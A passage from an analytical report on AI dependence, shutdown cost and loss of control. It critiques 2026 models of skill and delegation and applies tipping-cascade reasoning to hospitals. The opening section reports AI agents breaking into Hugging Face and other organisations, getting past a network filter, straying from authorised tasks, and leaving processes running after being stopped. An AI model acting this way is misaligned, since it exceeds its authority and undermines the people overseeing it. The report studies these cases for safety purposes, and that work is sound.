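ChatGPT was four months old at the time. The quick recovery shows that people can easily give up AI after a few months of casual use, or at least easily keep using it in secret. It is weak evidence of what it would cost to withdraw AI from a firm where 90% of code changes now carry an AI label.

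### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have also stopped some of their own work despite competitive pressure to continue. OpenAI found in July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got past a network filter, it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and set no date for restarting. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted outside evaluations of their hacking abilities and some riskier training for several weeks.

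These decisions count against the claim that competition already makes stopping impossible. Two leading rivals each gave up weeks of progress, and OpenAI also gave up a product launch.

However, hardly anyone depended on what the companies stopped. A training run can usually resume where it left off. Customers could not have come to depend on a model they never had, and GPT-6 Astra was still on sale. Under the four-part breakdown, the companies lost some output and almost nothing else. The cascade hypothesis predicts small losses from stopping at that stage, so the pauses cannot refute it. The evidence against it would be stronger if a company had withdrawn, for safety reasons, a model that thousands of firms had used every day for a year.

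The reply is mostly right, but it understates how much the September pause affected. OpenAI's staff use its best models for research, and the pause covered running those models with tools, so some daily work inside the company probably stopped too. The company has published no figures on the effect. Such figures would be useful, because an AI developer working without its own best models would be a much better test than a delayed launch.

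The pauses do show that stopping is easiest before release. A developer that finds a fault then can shelve the model on its own authority. After release, shelving it would also affect customers who may have rebuilt their work around it.

### Rules for keeping a way back

Some safety engineers want AI to run only if it can be stopped. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply methods from industries such as aviation to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change its software. They base the company's controls on published documents. One of the eight hazards they list is a set-up in which dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or rollback (a return to an earlier working version).

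They draw three requirements from it. The company must not let such dependencies arise. If they arise anyway, it must notice them and restore its ability to shut down and roll back before the AI takes any further action that affects safety. If the company has already suffered losses because it could not stop the AI, it must cut the AI off by other means, such as isolating it from the network or cancelling its credentials, and redesign the set-up before using it again.

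The requirement to restore the ability to work without the AI before continuing would act as a stabilising link, because it halts the growth of dependence once shutdown has become too hard. But the company has to notice the dependency, and a company with poor oversight is the least likely to do so. Obeying the rule also means stopping at least part of what the AI does, so the company incurs the shutdown cost that the rule is meant to limit. In the hospital's first year, the rule would have slowed reporting for a few days. In the fifth year, it would have left up to 1,100 scans a day unread, and the managers would have asked for an exemption. The Pentagon's memo allowed exemptions where no viable alternative existed, so the most dependent users would be the first to qualify.

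Weak checking makes other requirements on the list more costly to meet. If AI output has spread without proper checks and caused losses, Carlucci and colleagues want the company to trace everything that used it, audit those systems for damage and return the software to a state known to be safe. This becomes harder the longer the unchecked work goes on. They describe how AI-written code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge new AI work. After a year or two, a company might have no version left that it could confidently call safe.

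Stopping an agent can itself do damage. In one catalogue of failures, an agent leaves processes running after someone stops it, or is cut off halfway through a change and leaves the software corrupted. Engineers who know what an agent is doing can time the stop to avoid most of this damage.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for who would give the order. Published frameworks describe a power to pause or restrict a model, or to fall back on a weaker trusted model or a human-led process, but no published document names who holds that power. By contrast, a senior safety officer has explicit authority to allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may well have assigned the power to stop internally. They had no access to operational data, so the hazards they describe are things to look for, not findings about any real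 company.

The surest way to find out whether a planned fallback works is to use it. Fable 5 does this on a small scale. It passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and so tests that route every day. The hospital could switch its AI off for one day a month and count what goes wrong. If each drill has an even chance of exposing any given unlisted link, such as the urgency flag, four drills would expose about 94% of them. The doctors would also get some practice working without the AI, and the managers could measure the shutdown cost instead of guessing it.

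A one-day shutdown drill will make a long shutdown look easier than it is, because ten doctors can work late for one day to clear a backlog, but not for a month. Staff who know the date will also postpone difficult cases until the system is back. A longer, unannounced drill would give a more accurate result, but it would be harder to run, and a hospital that badly needs the result is likely to be unable to run it.

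## Do models of people and AI together contain a point of no return?

How much unaided practice the hospital's doctors would need depends on how skill and AI use affect each other over time. Several researchers published equations for this in 2026. Two of the models have a threshold beyond which skill keeps falling, although a threshold alone does not create a point of no return. Two other papers claim a similar threshold, but their printed equations do not produce one.

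### Skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi model one person who does many similar tasks, hands some of them to an AI system and gets feedback on the results. Skill, s, is how well the person does the task unaided, from 0 to 1. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks that go to AI. It measures use, not dependence, but someone with high delegation and low skill would lose a great deal if the AI went away. The two variables follow these equations:

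ds/dt = s·(1 − s)·[(1 − p)·(1 − s) − Δ·p·s]

dp/dt = κ·p·(1 − p)·[(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)·(1 − s) is learning. People learn only from the tasks they keep, and they learn more slowly as there is less left to learn. The term Δ·p·s is forgetting, and Δ sets its strength relative to learning. In the second equation, A is the AI's skill, and the two squares measure how far the person and the AI each fall short of perfect work. People hand over more tasks when the AI does better than they do, and take tasks back when it does worse. κ sets how fast they adjust.

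Neither skill nor delegation has two stable outcomes when the other is held fixed. If a manager fixes the share of tasks delegated at p, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δ·p), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, delegating a third of the tasks leads to a skill of 0.5, and delegating 90% leads to about 0.05. Skill falls smoothly as the manager raises p and recovers along the same path when p comes down. If skill is fixed instead, delegation goes to 100% for a person who is worse than the AI and to zero for one who is better.

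When skill and delegation can both change, the model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. The boundary between their basins runs through a saddle point, where neither variable changes but almost any small push sends them towards one outcome or the other. At the saddle, skill s equals the AI's skill A, and delegation p equals (1 − A)/(1 − A + Δ·A). For A = 0.5 and Δ = 2, that is a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third.

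Two trainee radiologists who are both exactly as good as this AI, at 0.5, can move in opposite directions depending on how much they delegate. The one who delegates 25% of her scans improves at a speed of 0.25 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 0.031. She becomes better than the AI, takes scans back and gets more practice. The one who delegates 40% has a speed of 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.025. She becomes worse than the AI, hands over more scans and ends up unable to read any. Delegation lowers skill and lower skill raises delegation, and this coupling creates a boundary that neither variable has alone, much as two linked lakes could tip when neither would have done so by itself. A survey of AI use would record the 25% and 40% but not the direction in which each trainee's skill is moving.

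Huang and Vishnoi prove that the low-skill region grows as AI skill rises, and that it fills the whole space as AI skill approaches 1. At A = 0.8 the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 0.11. The boundary never falls as skill rises, so for a trainee at 0.5 it now lies at 0.11 or lower, and the one who delegates 25% is on the low-skill side. She starts taking work back only after she becomes more skilled than the AI, and a better AI raises the skill she needs while she is practising less. In a version of the model where the AI keeps improving, the boundary can move past a person who was on the high-skill side.

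The trainee's results look good while her skill declines, because the AI does better work than she would. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage always ends, at the latest when she would have caught up with the AI by practising without it. For someone who starts with a skill of 0.1, that limit is about 3 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 13 if it is 0.9. They assume that anyone who keeps practising eventually reaches perfect skill, and so beats any imperfect AI. In work where AI is already better than the best people can become, delegating would keep producing better results for as long as the AI was available.

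Some changes to the model reduce the loss of skill. If people learn from reading the AI's output, the low-skill state rises above zero, to 0.17 when Δ = 2, A = 0.5 and learning from AI is half as strong as forgetting. If the AI's work is only as good as the person directing it, the loop disappears, because there is no gap in quality to drive delegation. Under assumptions between these two, both outcomes persist, although the evidence for many of the variations is simulation rather than proof.

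### Is the boundary a point of no return?

Someone who has crossed the boundary will lose all skill if everyone keeps behaving as the equations describe, but the boundary is a point of no return only if crossing back is too difficult.

Suppose a manager bans AI for a trainee whose skill has fallen to 0.1. With p = 0, the first equation becomes ds/dt = s·(1 − s)², and her skill returns to 0.5 in 3.1 time units. The fall from 0.5 to 0.1 took 5.1 units under full delegation with Δ = 2. Even from 0.01, relearning to 0.5 takes only 5.6 units. Once the ban ends, she has to keep delegation below a third (for an AI at 0.5), or her skill will start to decline again.

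So in this model a ban on AI can always reverse the loss of skill, provided people can tolerate the drop in quality. Unaided work at a skill of 0.1 has a squared shortfall of 0.81, compared with 0.04 for an AI at 0.8, so quality collapses on the first day of the ban. A training programme could accept that for one student, but a hospital with 1,500 scans a day probably could not. The equations set no limit on the losses an organisation can bear, so they cannot show when a ban becomes impractical.

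### Where does the threshold of 0.85 come from?

Park and colleagues describe a whole population with similar equations, where H is human capability, D is delegation and K is the AI's capability:

dH/dt = α·(H + ε)·(1 − H)·(1 − D) − β·H·D

dD/dt = D·(1 − D)·[γ·(K − H) + δ·D]

Here α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting and γ the response to the gap between AI and people. Setting ε to 0.01 lets people learn even when they start with no capability. The main addition is peer pressure, δ. If γ and δ are equal and 30% of the work is delegated, people keep handing over tasks until their own capability exceeds the AI's by 0.3.

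Park and colleagues' stability results follow from these equations. Full dependence is stable for every K. Full capability is stable while K is below 1, because a small amount of delegation then changes at the rate γ·(K − 1), which is negative. When K reaches 1, the saddle merges with the full-capability state and only dependence remains stable. The tipping point of the equations is therefore K = 1, when AI matches a fully capable person.

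The paper's threshold of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with random disturbances and a 5% chance at each step that the AI fails. Average capability at the end stays above 0.80 for K below 0.80, then falls to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The threshold is the value of K at which final average capability falls most steeply. Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to noise, which pushes people over the basin boundary early.

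The starting point probably matters at least as much. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and a delegation of about 0.1. If α equals β and γ equals δ, the saddle at K = 0.85 has a capability of 0.92 and a delegation of 0.07. The population starts with less capability and more delegation than that, so the equations lead to dependence even without noise. When Park and colleagues start the equations at 0.95 and 0.02 instead, capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. The figure of 0.85 applies to one starting population, and a more skilled one would stay capable at higher values of K.

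It is also hard to reproduce because the simulation sets "scope", the share of tasks AI can do, to 0.7, but scope appears in neither equation. Park and colleagues vary scope and other settings and find thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.92, so a steep drop is a robust feature of their simulation.

They then estimate K for real systems by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests, in general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. The average is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, which would mean AI passed the threshold in March 2023. They call these values upper bounds, because tests can overstate competence at real work. They also say the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the existence of a threshold, which they regard as a hypothesis. They base each forgetting rate on a single observed decline, in education, endoscopy, navigation or aviation,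 and also fit the model to school test scores.

The paper claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Its supplement says capability would take about 2,000 time units to rise from zero to 0.5 after people stop using AI. The printed equation, with the same values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, gives about 92. The larger figure equals 1/(α·ε), which would be right if people kept learning at their slow initial rate, but in the equation learning speeds up as capability grows. The main text gives a recovery time of 78 units for the same ε. If forgetting is as fast as learning, a fall from 0.8 to 0.01 under full delegation takes about 88 units. On these numbers, a decade of decline would take roughly a decade to undo, assuming people could do without AI in the meantime.

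### Practice quotas and deliberate failures

Park and colleagues test two ways of keeping people in practice when K is 0.9. The first requires people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI. The second has the AI fail at random, which forces everyone to work unaided for a while. The table shows the average capability at the end of the simulation.

| Share of tasks or time without AI | Compulsory practice | Random AI failures |
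|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| 5% | – | 0.160 |
| 10% | 0.218 | – |
| 12% | – | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.305 | 0.278 |
| 25% | – | 0.346 |
| 30% | 0.418 | – |
| 40% | 0.528 | – |

The practice column starts higher because those runs already include failures in 5% of steps. Park and colleagues report that a 20% quota preserves 92% more capability, and that failures in a quarter of steps raise it 2.7-fold. Both figures are relative to a very low base. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, and with a 20% quota they lose 62% of it instead of 80%. Only the 40% quota keeps them above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient.

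A shutdown drill on one working day a month is close to the 5% row, so it would barely slow the loss of skill. The table covers only skill, and the simulation leaves out the harm that failures cause. In practice, an AI that broke down one day in five would leave hundreds of scans unread each time. Planned practice gives at least as much capability as a 20% failure rate, and managers can schedule it for a quiet day.

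In Park and colleagues' equation, if people delegate everything outside the quota, capability falls almost to zero unless the quota exceeds β/(α + β), where α is the rate of learning and β the rate of forgetting. This threshold is half of all tasks if people forget as fast as they learn, but only one task in eleven if they learn ten times as fast. The rates fitted to school test scores would put it at about a quarter. The simulated gains are smoother than this threshold implies, perhaps because AI covers only part of the work in the simulations.

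Huang and Vishnoi's equation has no such minimum. With Δ = 2, a 20% practice quota holds skill at 0.11 and a 40% quota holds it at 0.25. But the low-skill state disappears only when the required practice by itself makes people better than the AI, which takes a quota of two thirds for an AI with skill 0.5 and eight ninths for an AI with skill 0.8. A modest quota leaves people with some skill to rebuild from, though they remain on the low-skill side of the boundary.

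Changing what people gain from delegating can move the boundary. Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty λ to every use of AI, such as extra paperwork or a grade that rewards practice. The penalty makes people treat the AI as if its skill A were a lower value, Â, where (1 − Â)² = (1 − A)² + λ. With λ = 0.21, people delegate to an AI at 0.8 as they would to an AI at 0.5, which puts the trainee who delegates 25% back on the safe side of the boundary. The high-skill region also grows if people cut back on AI twice as fast after it does worse than they do.

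One objection is that people can spend the time they save on other skills. Park and colleagues modeled this with two skills and found a small gain in average capability when people put all the freed time into the skill that AI could not yet replace. Once AI was good at both, both skills collapsed. The model assumes that people forget every skill in the same way and cannot turn to a third skill or invent new work.

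### Two models without the threshold they claim

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the AI's own training to the loop. People who rely on AI think less and write less original text, AI companies train new models on that text, and the models get worse. The variables are human cognition H, data quality Q and model capability M, and u is the share of thinking that people hand to AI:

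dH/dt = a·(1 − u) − b·u·H + r₁

dQ/dt = c·H − d·α·u·M + r₂

dM/dt = e·Q − f·β·α·u·M + r₃

The r terms stand for outside help, such as education or careful selection of training data. Wu and colleagues say that a high-capability state becomes unstable when u passes a critical value, and that the system then moves to a degraded state.

The printed equations do not behave like this. For any fixed u they are linear, so they have at most one resting point. That point is stable for every u above zero, because cognition returns to its resting value at the rate b·u, and disturbances to data quality and model capability also die away. The paper's diagram has an arrow from model capability back to human cognition, but neither M nor Q appears in the equation for H, so the equations leave out that feedback.

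Wu and colleagues place the critical value where the curve of resting data quality against u changes most sharply. In their equations, that curve has the form X/u + Y, with X and Y constant, and it gets steadily steeper as u falls to 0, so the location of the threshold depends on the range of u plotted. The three regimes in the paper's simulation are three sets of chosen parameters. The model behaves like the case in which a manager fixes delegation, where more AI use means a gradual decline. To get a threshold, u would have to respond to the other variables. The gradual decline could still be serious. The paper offers its equations as a way to think about feedback, not as a validated model.

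Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, turns to institutions, which makes his model the closest of the four to the oversight capacity of a government or a company. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slow, hidden risks. In his account, AI systems that amplify whatever is attracting attention keep officials busy with emergencies, experts in prevention leave or move to other work, and the institution delegates more decisions because it can no longer make them well. Capacity C and delegation D change from year to year:

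next year's C = C·(1 − δ·D − α, if capacity goes unused)

D = f(S, 1/C)

S is how strongly AI amplifies attention to crises. Sahoo takes the rates δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09 from studies of outsourcing, skill loss and organisational memory. At these rates, an institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement would lose 17% of its capacity a year, and half of it in under four years.

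Capacity in Sahoo's equation can stay level or fall but cannot grow, although he writes that the system has two stable outcomes, depending on its initial capacity. Higher initial capacity only delays the decline unless delegation is exactly zero, and even then any loss is permanent. He never specifies the function f, so nobody can derive a second stable state from it. One of his charts shows capacity recovering under a full set of reforms, including protected budgets for prevention, but the printed equation cannot produce that recovery.

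The same gap weakens his test of robustness. He tries slow, middling and fast rates of loss, and the model reaches an irreversible threshold after 40 to 50, 15 to 20 and 8 to 12 years respectively. The end point never changes, which he finds reassuring, but an equation in which capacity can only shrink has no other end point. His supporting data come from US federal budgets. By his count, the spending he classes as prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. He says this was a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since total federal spending was well over $2 trillion in 2007. Spending is also only a rough measure of capacity, and AI played little part in these budgets for most of the period. His mechanism is plausible, but the model does not test it.

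### What the models leave out

| Model | Variables | What feeds back | Two stable outcomes? | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill, delegation | Delegation lowers skill, and low skill raises delegation | Derived for any AI skill between 0 and 1 | None |
| Park and colleagues | Capability, delegation | The same, plus peer pressure | Derived for K below 1, but the 0.85 comes from simulation | One decline in each of four fields, and school test scores |
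| Wu and colleagues | Cognition, data quality, model capability | Data and models affect each other, but neither affects cognition | Claimed, but the equations have only one | None |
| Sahoo | Institutional capacity, delegation | Delegation lowers capacity, and low capacity raises delegation | Asserted, since f is unspecified and capacity cannot grow | Rates from earlier studies, and US budgets |

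The two derivations are sound, but they depend on what each model assumes about why people delegate. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) includes crowding, which makes AI use less attractive as more people adopt it. Lost skill still pushes people towards AI, but the basic version of the model has two stable outcomes only if that push is stronger than the crowding. Otherwise the population settles at a mixture of AI users and non-users. With a more complicated form of crowding, tipping can occur even when the push is weaker. A model without a stabilising link such as crowding is more likely to contain a trap.

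None of the four models in the table treats shutdown cost as a variable. The closest variable is the performance gap that drives delegation in the models of Huang and Vishnoi and of Park and colleagues, which corresponds to the output lost when a person does a task without AI. The four models omit rebuilding time, knock-on failures, uncertainty and any charge for switching the AI off, although Huang and Vishnoi do consider a charge for using it.

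Adding one to their model is simple. Suppose an organisation has rebuilt its work around AI, so that each task done without it carries an extra penalty of 0.21 on the scale of squared shortfalls. People then treat the AI as better than it is, the reverse of the effect of the charge λ. An AI at 0.5 attracts as much work as one at 0.8 would without the penalty, because (1 − 0.5)² − 0.21 = 0.04 = (1 − 0.8)². The trainee with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 25% of her scans would have recovered without this penalty, but with it she loses her skill, although the AI has not improved.

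## Would coupling bring an AI point of no return forward, and would there be warning?

No published model combines dependence, oversight capacity and shutdown cost, so the example here uses the lake equation for all three. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of them in a real organisation.

Suppose each variable starts at −1, a healthy state, and high values mean heavy dependence, lost oversight or a prohibitive shutdown cost. As AI capability grows, the pressure on each variable rises steadily from zero in year 0, but at different speeds. Without coupling, the pressure would reach the threshold of 0.385 in year 4 for dependence, year 7 for loss of oversight and year 8 for shutdown cost.

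In the coupled model, dependence pushes oversight, and lost oversight pushes shutdown cost. Each link adds a pressure of d·(x + 1), which is zero when the variable doing the pushing is healthy. With d = 0.1, tipped dependence adds about 0.215 to the pressure on oversight, which lowers its effective tipping point from 0.385 to about 0.17. The pressure on oversight had already passed 0.17 in year 3.1, so oversight fails as soon as dependence has tipped. Shutdown cost then tips for the same reason. The table shows the year in which each variable tips under different links.

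| Links | Dependence | Loss of oversight | Shutdown cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Each pushes the next, d = 0.05 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Each pushes the next, d = 0.1 | 4.0 | soon after 4 | soon after 4 |
| The same, and shutdown cost pushes dependence | 3.9 | soon after 3.9 | soon after 3.9 |

How soon the variables tip depends on how fast they respond. If one unit of time in the equation is a week, all three have tipped before year 5. If it is a month, the variables take longer to move after crossing their thresholds, so the last one tips in about year 6, compared with about year 9 without links.

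The links don't change the date when dependence, the first element, tips, and even closing the loop moves that date by only about seven weeks. They remove the gap between the first tipping date and the last. If people lose the ability to take back control as soon as dependence tips, coupling makes almost no difference to the point of no return. If they can recover as long as they still understand their systems or can stop them at an acceptable cost, coupling brings the point of no return forward by up to four years. Someone who tracked only shutdown cost would see it at half its critical pressure in year 4 and would expect four more years before it tipped.

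In this example, if d is below about 0.077, oversight does not fail straight after dependence, though it still fails earlier than it would alone.

### Coupling does more to block the way back

Suppose all three variables are identical and linked in a ring, so that dependence pushes oversight, lost oversight pushes shutdown cost, and shutdown cost pushes dependence. With d = 0.1, each follows

dx/dt = x − x³ + c + 0.1·(x + 1) = 1.1·x − x³ + c + 0.1

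and the formula for a single lake gives a threshold of 2·√((1.1/3)³) − 0.1 = 0.344. The ring tips at 11% less pressure than a lone system. To recover, it needs the pressure to fall to −0.544 instead of −0.385, which is 41% further.

These percentages depend on where the scale of pressure has its zero. Measured as fertiliser load, the lakes would turn murky at 97 instead of 100 and clear at 28 instead of 40. The ratio between the two shifts does not depend on the scale. The link lowers the recovery point by 0.159 and the tipping point by 0.041, so it hinders recovery nearly four times as much as it hastens tipping.

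This is because each variable pushes the next one weakly until it has moved far from its healthy state. When the ring is about to tip, each variable is only about 0.4 away from that state. When the ring is about to recover, each is still about 1.6 away, so it pushes the next one away from recovery with about four times the force.

A point of no return depends on the cost of going back, so this affects it more than the earlier tipping does. Suppose the pressure on every variable grows at the rate that would tip a lone system in year 8, and the largest cut in pressure people could bear is 1.0.

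| | Tips in year | Point of no return | Years in which people could still go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable alone | 8.0 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| Ring of three, d = 0.1 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 2.3 |

Coupling brings tipping forward by ten months and the point of no return by more than three years. If people could bear a cut of only 0.85, they would still have about 20 months to act after a lone system tipped, but the ring's tipping point would also be its point of no return.

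The result depends on the form of the link. Some climate modellers halve the link, as *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) does, and with the same d the ring then tips at 0.364 and recovers at −0.464. Both shifts are about half as large, but the one that hinders recovery is still much larger than the other. If the link is d·x, so that a healthy neighbour actively protects, the ring tips at 0.444, later than a lone system, and recovers at −0.444. Recovery is harder in all three versions, but the ring tips earlier only in the two where today's thresholds already include the neighbours' good health, so harder recovery is the safer prediction.

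It also means that a temporary rise in pressure can do permanent damage. Reviewing Wunderling's climate simulations, Fang and colleagues describe how a period of too much warming can tip one element and "lock in" the change, which lowers the thresholds of others. In the ring, a rise in pressure to 0.36 would tip all three variables if it lasted long enough, and they would stay tipped after the pressure returned to zero, whereas a lone variable would recover. A hospital that relied heavily on AI during a two-year staff shortage might likewise stay tipped after it filled the vacancies.

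It also matters where people start the repair. In the one-way chain they can begin with dependence, which no other variable pushes, and it recovers at the usual −0.385. In a ring, every variable has a tipped neighbour. If the pressure on the other two stays at 0.2, dependence recovers only at about −0.60, and the other two remain tipped. If people cut the pressure on all three together, it must fall to −0.544 on each. An organisation that retrained its staff but left its contracts and software unchanged would be attempting the harder repair.

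### One link with the opposite sign

Now suppose the hospital requires its doctors to read more scans unaided as its use of AI rises. Dependence then strengthens oversight, so the link between them is negative (d = −0.1). In the one-way example, dependence still tips in year 4, but oversight holds until about year 11 instead of failing at the same time. Shutdown cost tips in year 7.8, close to when it would tip on its own. Klose and colleagues report the same pattern for a chain of three systems, where adding a negative link kept tipping from spreading to all three.

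Suppose instead that the stabilising link runs from shutdown cost to dependence, so that rising shutdown cost frightens managers into cutting dependence, while the other two links stay destabilising. Shutdown cost has barely moved when dependence is about to tip, so the link delays that tipping by only about seven weeks, and the cascade goes ahead. Afterwards the link makes return easier, because dependence now recovers at about −0.17. The Pentagon's search for more suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic resembles this case.

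A stabilising link prevents a cascade if it responds to the variable that tips first, but can only help with repair afterwards if it responds to the one that tips last.

### Can people see it coming?

The main objection to the whole comparison is that people, unlike ice sheets, can foresee danger, bargain and legislate. A hospital manager who reads about the danger in year 2 can act that year. Jedlička, who complains that gradual scenarios omit corrective feedback, goes further and argues that expectations about AI can change its course before the technology arrives. He calls the point at which they do so a "social singularity". A prediction of lost control could then turn out wrong because it led people to prevent the loss.

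His own sources show that expectations can also work the other way. He cites the sociologist Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers each foresee a failure and withdraw their money.

For dependence on AI, the outcome depends largely on whether the people who foresee the problem can bind their competitors. Suppose two hospitals compete for a contract worth €5 million a year, which goes to the cheaper one, or is split if they cost the same. Keeping doctors in practice costs €1 million a year, and letting their skills go will eventually cost €3 million. If both hospitals keep their doctors in practice, each gains €1.5 million. If neither does, each loses €0.5 million. If only one does, it loses €1 million and its rival gains €2 million. Both managers can see all of this, and both will still stop, because stopping leaves each hospital better off whatever the other does.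 If a regulator requires both to keep their doctors in practice, each is €2 million better off than if both had stopped.

In the example with years, this foresight can be modelled as a change in pressure. If people offset a quarter of the pressure as it builds, dependence tips in year 5.3 instead of year 4. If fear of falling behind adds a quarter to the pressure, dependence tips in year 3.2. Awareness of AI's importance could lead to either response.

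A law's timing matters as much as its strength. If a law that takes 0.2 off the pressure on dependence is in force by year 4, dependence tips around year 6. If the same law takes effect in year 5, dependence has already tipped, and the law lowers the pressure only to 0.28, when recovery requires −0.385 or below. Legislators who wait for proof of harm would therefore pass a law that is too weak, though it would have been adequate a year earlier.

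Dependence also changes who makes the laws. Jedlička expects AI companies, together with workers and firms whose income depends on them, to form a political bloc that defends AI and makes further dependence seem normal. This adds another destabilising link to a cascade, because more people would lose from a shutdown as dependence grows. He expects the people whom AI displaces to organise against it, and thinks that today's threatened workers, many of them skilled professionals, may be better placed to do so than earlier ones. His historical examples are less encouraging. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, but he concedes that the direct effect was often short-lived. He also notes that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the order it attacked, and that past societies' escapes from technological traps don't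 prove that the next society will escape.

Early rules can last, whether they help or harm. Jedlička uses Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a commercial war between railways with different track widths, to show that political decisions set the course of technologies and become hard to reverse once organisations have built around them. By the same mechanism, a rule requiring every hospital AI system to use a common format would keep suppliers replaceable for decades, while a rule certifying only one vendor's format would lock hospitals in.

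He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate it differently. A slower country would keep people who can still do the work without AI, and could lend them to others. But it would also be under pressure to catch up, so whether the difference in speed helps depends on how much its firms compete with those in faster countries.

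Foresight is thus most likely to act as a stabilising link where one authority can set rules for all competitors and does so before dependence tips. AI developers also paused on their own in 2026, though mostly before customers depended on what they stopped. Where each organisation has to guess what its rivals will do, foresight may speed up the cascade.

Strong corrections can also keep a system from settling. When Klose and colleagues linked two systems with strong influences of opposite sign, they found a wide range of pressures with no stable state, where the pair cycled without end. With AI, rising dependence might alarm people into adopting strict rules. Dependence falls, the alarm fades, the rules lapse and dependence rises again. The society would not have passed a point of no return, but anyone who measured its dependence in a year when it was low could easily conclude that the danger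 was over.

### A warning that worked, on drones

The usual warning sign of a tipping point is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the point. This sign can fail in a domino cascade. In the invented example with d = 0.1, dependence recovers at a rate of 2 in year 0 and a rate of 0 just before it tips in year 4, when oversight still recovers at about 1.05 and shutdown cost at about 1.28. An isolated variable with a recovery rate of 1.05 would still be about a third short of the pressure needed to tip it. Only dependence gives a clear warning, and the other two tip because it does.

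The best recent test of such warnings in a system with a controller is *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025), in which drone engineers and aquatic ecologists deliberately damaged the propellers of small four-rotor drones. By "loss of control" they mean that a small disturbance sends the drone into a flight from which it cannot recover in time. Their main drone, which flew itself, consistently shot upwards out of control at about 30% blade damage, and occasionally did so at 15% in demanding conditions.

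They flew it 247 times for about a minute each, undamaged or with 10% or 15% damage to one propeller. It hovered, circled and followed the corners of a box, sometimes in wind from a large fan. They removed the slow trends from each rotor's speed readings and calculated the autocorrelation, which should rise as recovery slows.

| Blade damage | Flights | Chance that a damaged reading exceeds an undamaged one | Size of the rise, relative to the normal spread |
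|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 59% | 0.26 |
| 15% | 92 | 76% | 1.14 |

A chance of 50% would mean no difference. Both rises are statistically significant, and they largely held under different calculation settings. The drone's flight path was a much weaker sign of damage, since a drone with 10% damage followed almost the same path as an intact one. Its controller compensated for the damage, which also made the danger easy to miss. Good AI drafts can hide a decline in a doctor's skill in the same way.

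The signal from any single flight was weak, since a drone with 10% damage gave a higher reading than an intact one only 59 times in 100. An operator who grounded a drone on one reading would often be wrong. The 247 flights also exclude any that crashed. At 15% damage, runaway flights were so common in some tasks that the team completed fewer flights than planned, so the data may leave out some of the least stable flights.

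The method detected a strain that nobody had built into the experiment. Damage to the rear rotors raised autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sits at the back and adds to their load. A second drone, with a human pilot and more tolerant software, could hover with 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose with the damage.

van Beers and colleagues are clear about the limits. The signal does not tell an operator how far away the threshold is or what is causing the problem. It only has meaning in comparison with a normal state, so a system that was already close to instability when monitoring began might fail before the signal had moved much. And it needs a variable that carries the relevant information, which is still hard to find in many real systems.

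They also simulated a simple controlled system with two faults: a slight delay in carrying out commands and a sensor that exaggerated vibrations at one frequency. The system remained stable with either fault alone but became unstable with both, so it would have passed separate tests of the delay and the sensor. This is a small example of the cascade problem, and it arises from ordinary engineering, without a tipping element in the climate sense.

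### Why a society is harder to monitor than a drone

Rotor speed is an unusually good variable because it is both the controller's output and what moves the drone, so it captures the whole feedback loop. The team had 500 readings a second and calculated each autocorrelation from 300 of them, or 0.6 seconds of flight. Collecting 300 readings would take three centuries with a yearly national survey, 25 years with monthly figures and about ten months with daily ones.

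A hospital could therefore try something similar with daily data, though a national government mostly could not. In a radiology department, the closest equivalent to rotor speed may be the corrections that doctors make to AI drafts, since these are the output of oversight and feed straight into patients' reports. Managers could also measure recovery directly by counting the days it takes to clear the backlog each time the AI system goes down for a few hours. If the same length of outage took two days to clear in the first year, three in the second and six in the third, the department would be recovering more slowly, whatever its error rate. Part of the increase might come from having more patients, but that is also part of the problem if the department still has the same ten doctors.

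The drone team could also run tests that no hospital can. It made 50 flights without damage to establish a baseline, and found the threshold by going past it. A department that has used AI for five years has no AI-free version of itself for comparison, and the hospital next door may use the same vendor, which would make it a poor comparison too. The team also damaged one propeller at a time, while AI capability changes dependence, oversight and shutdown cost together.

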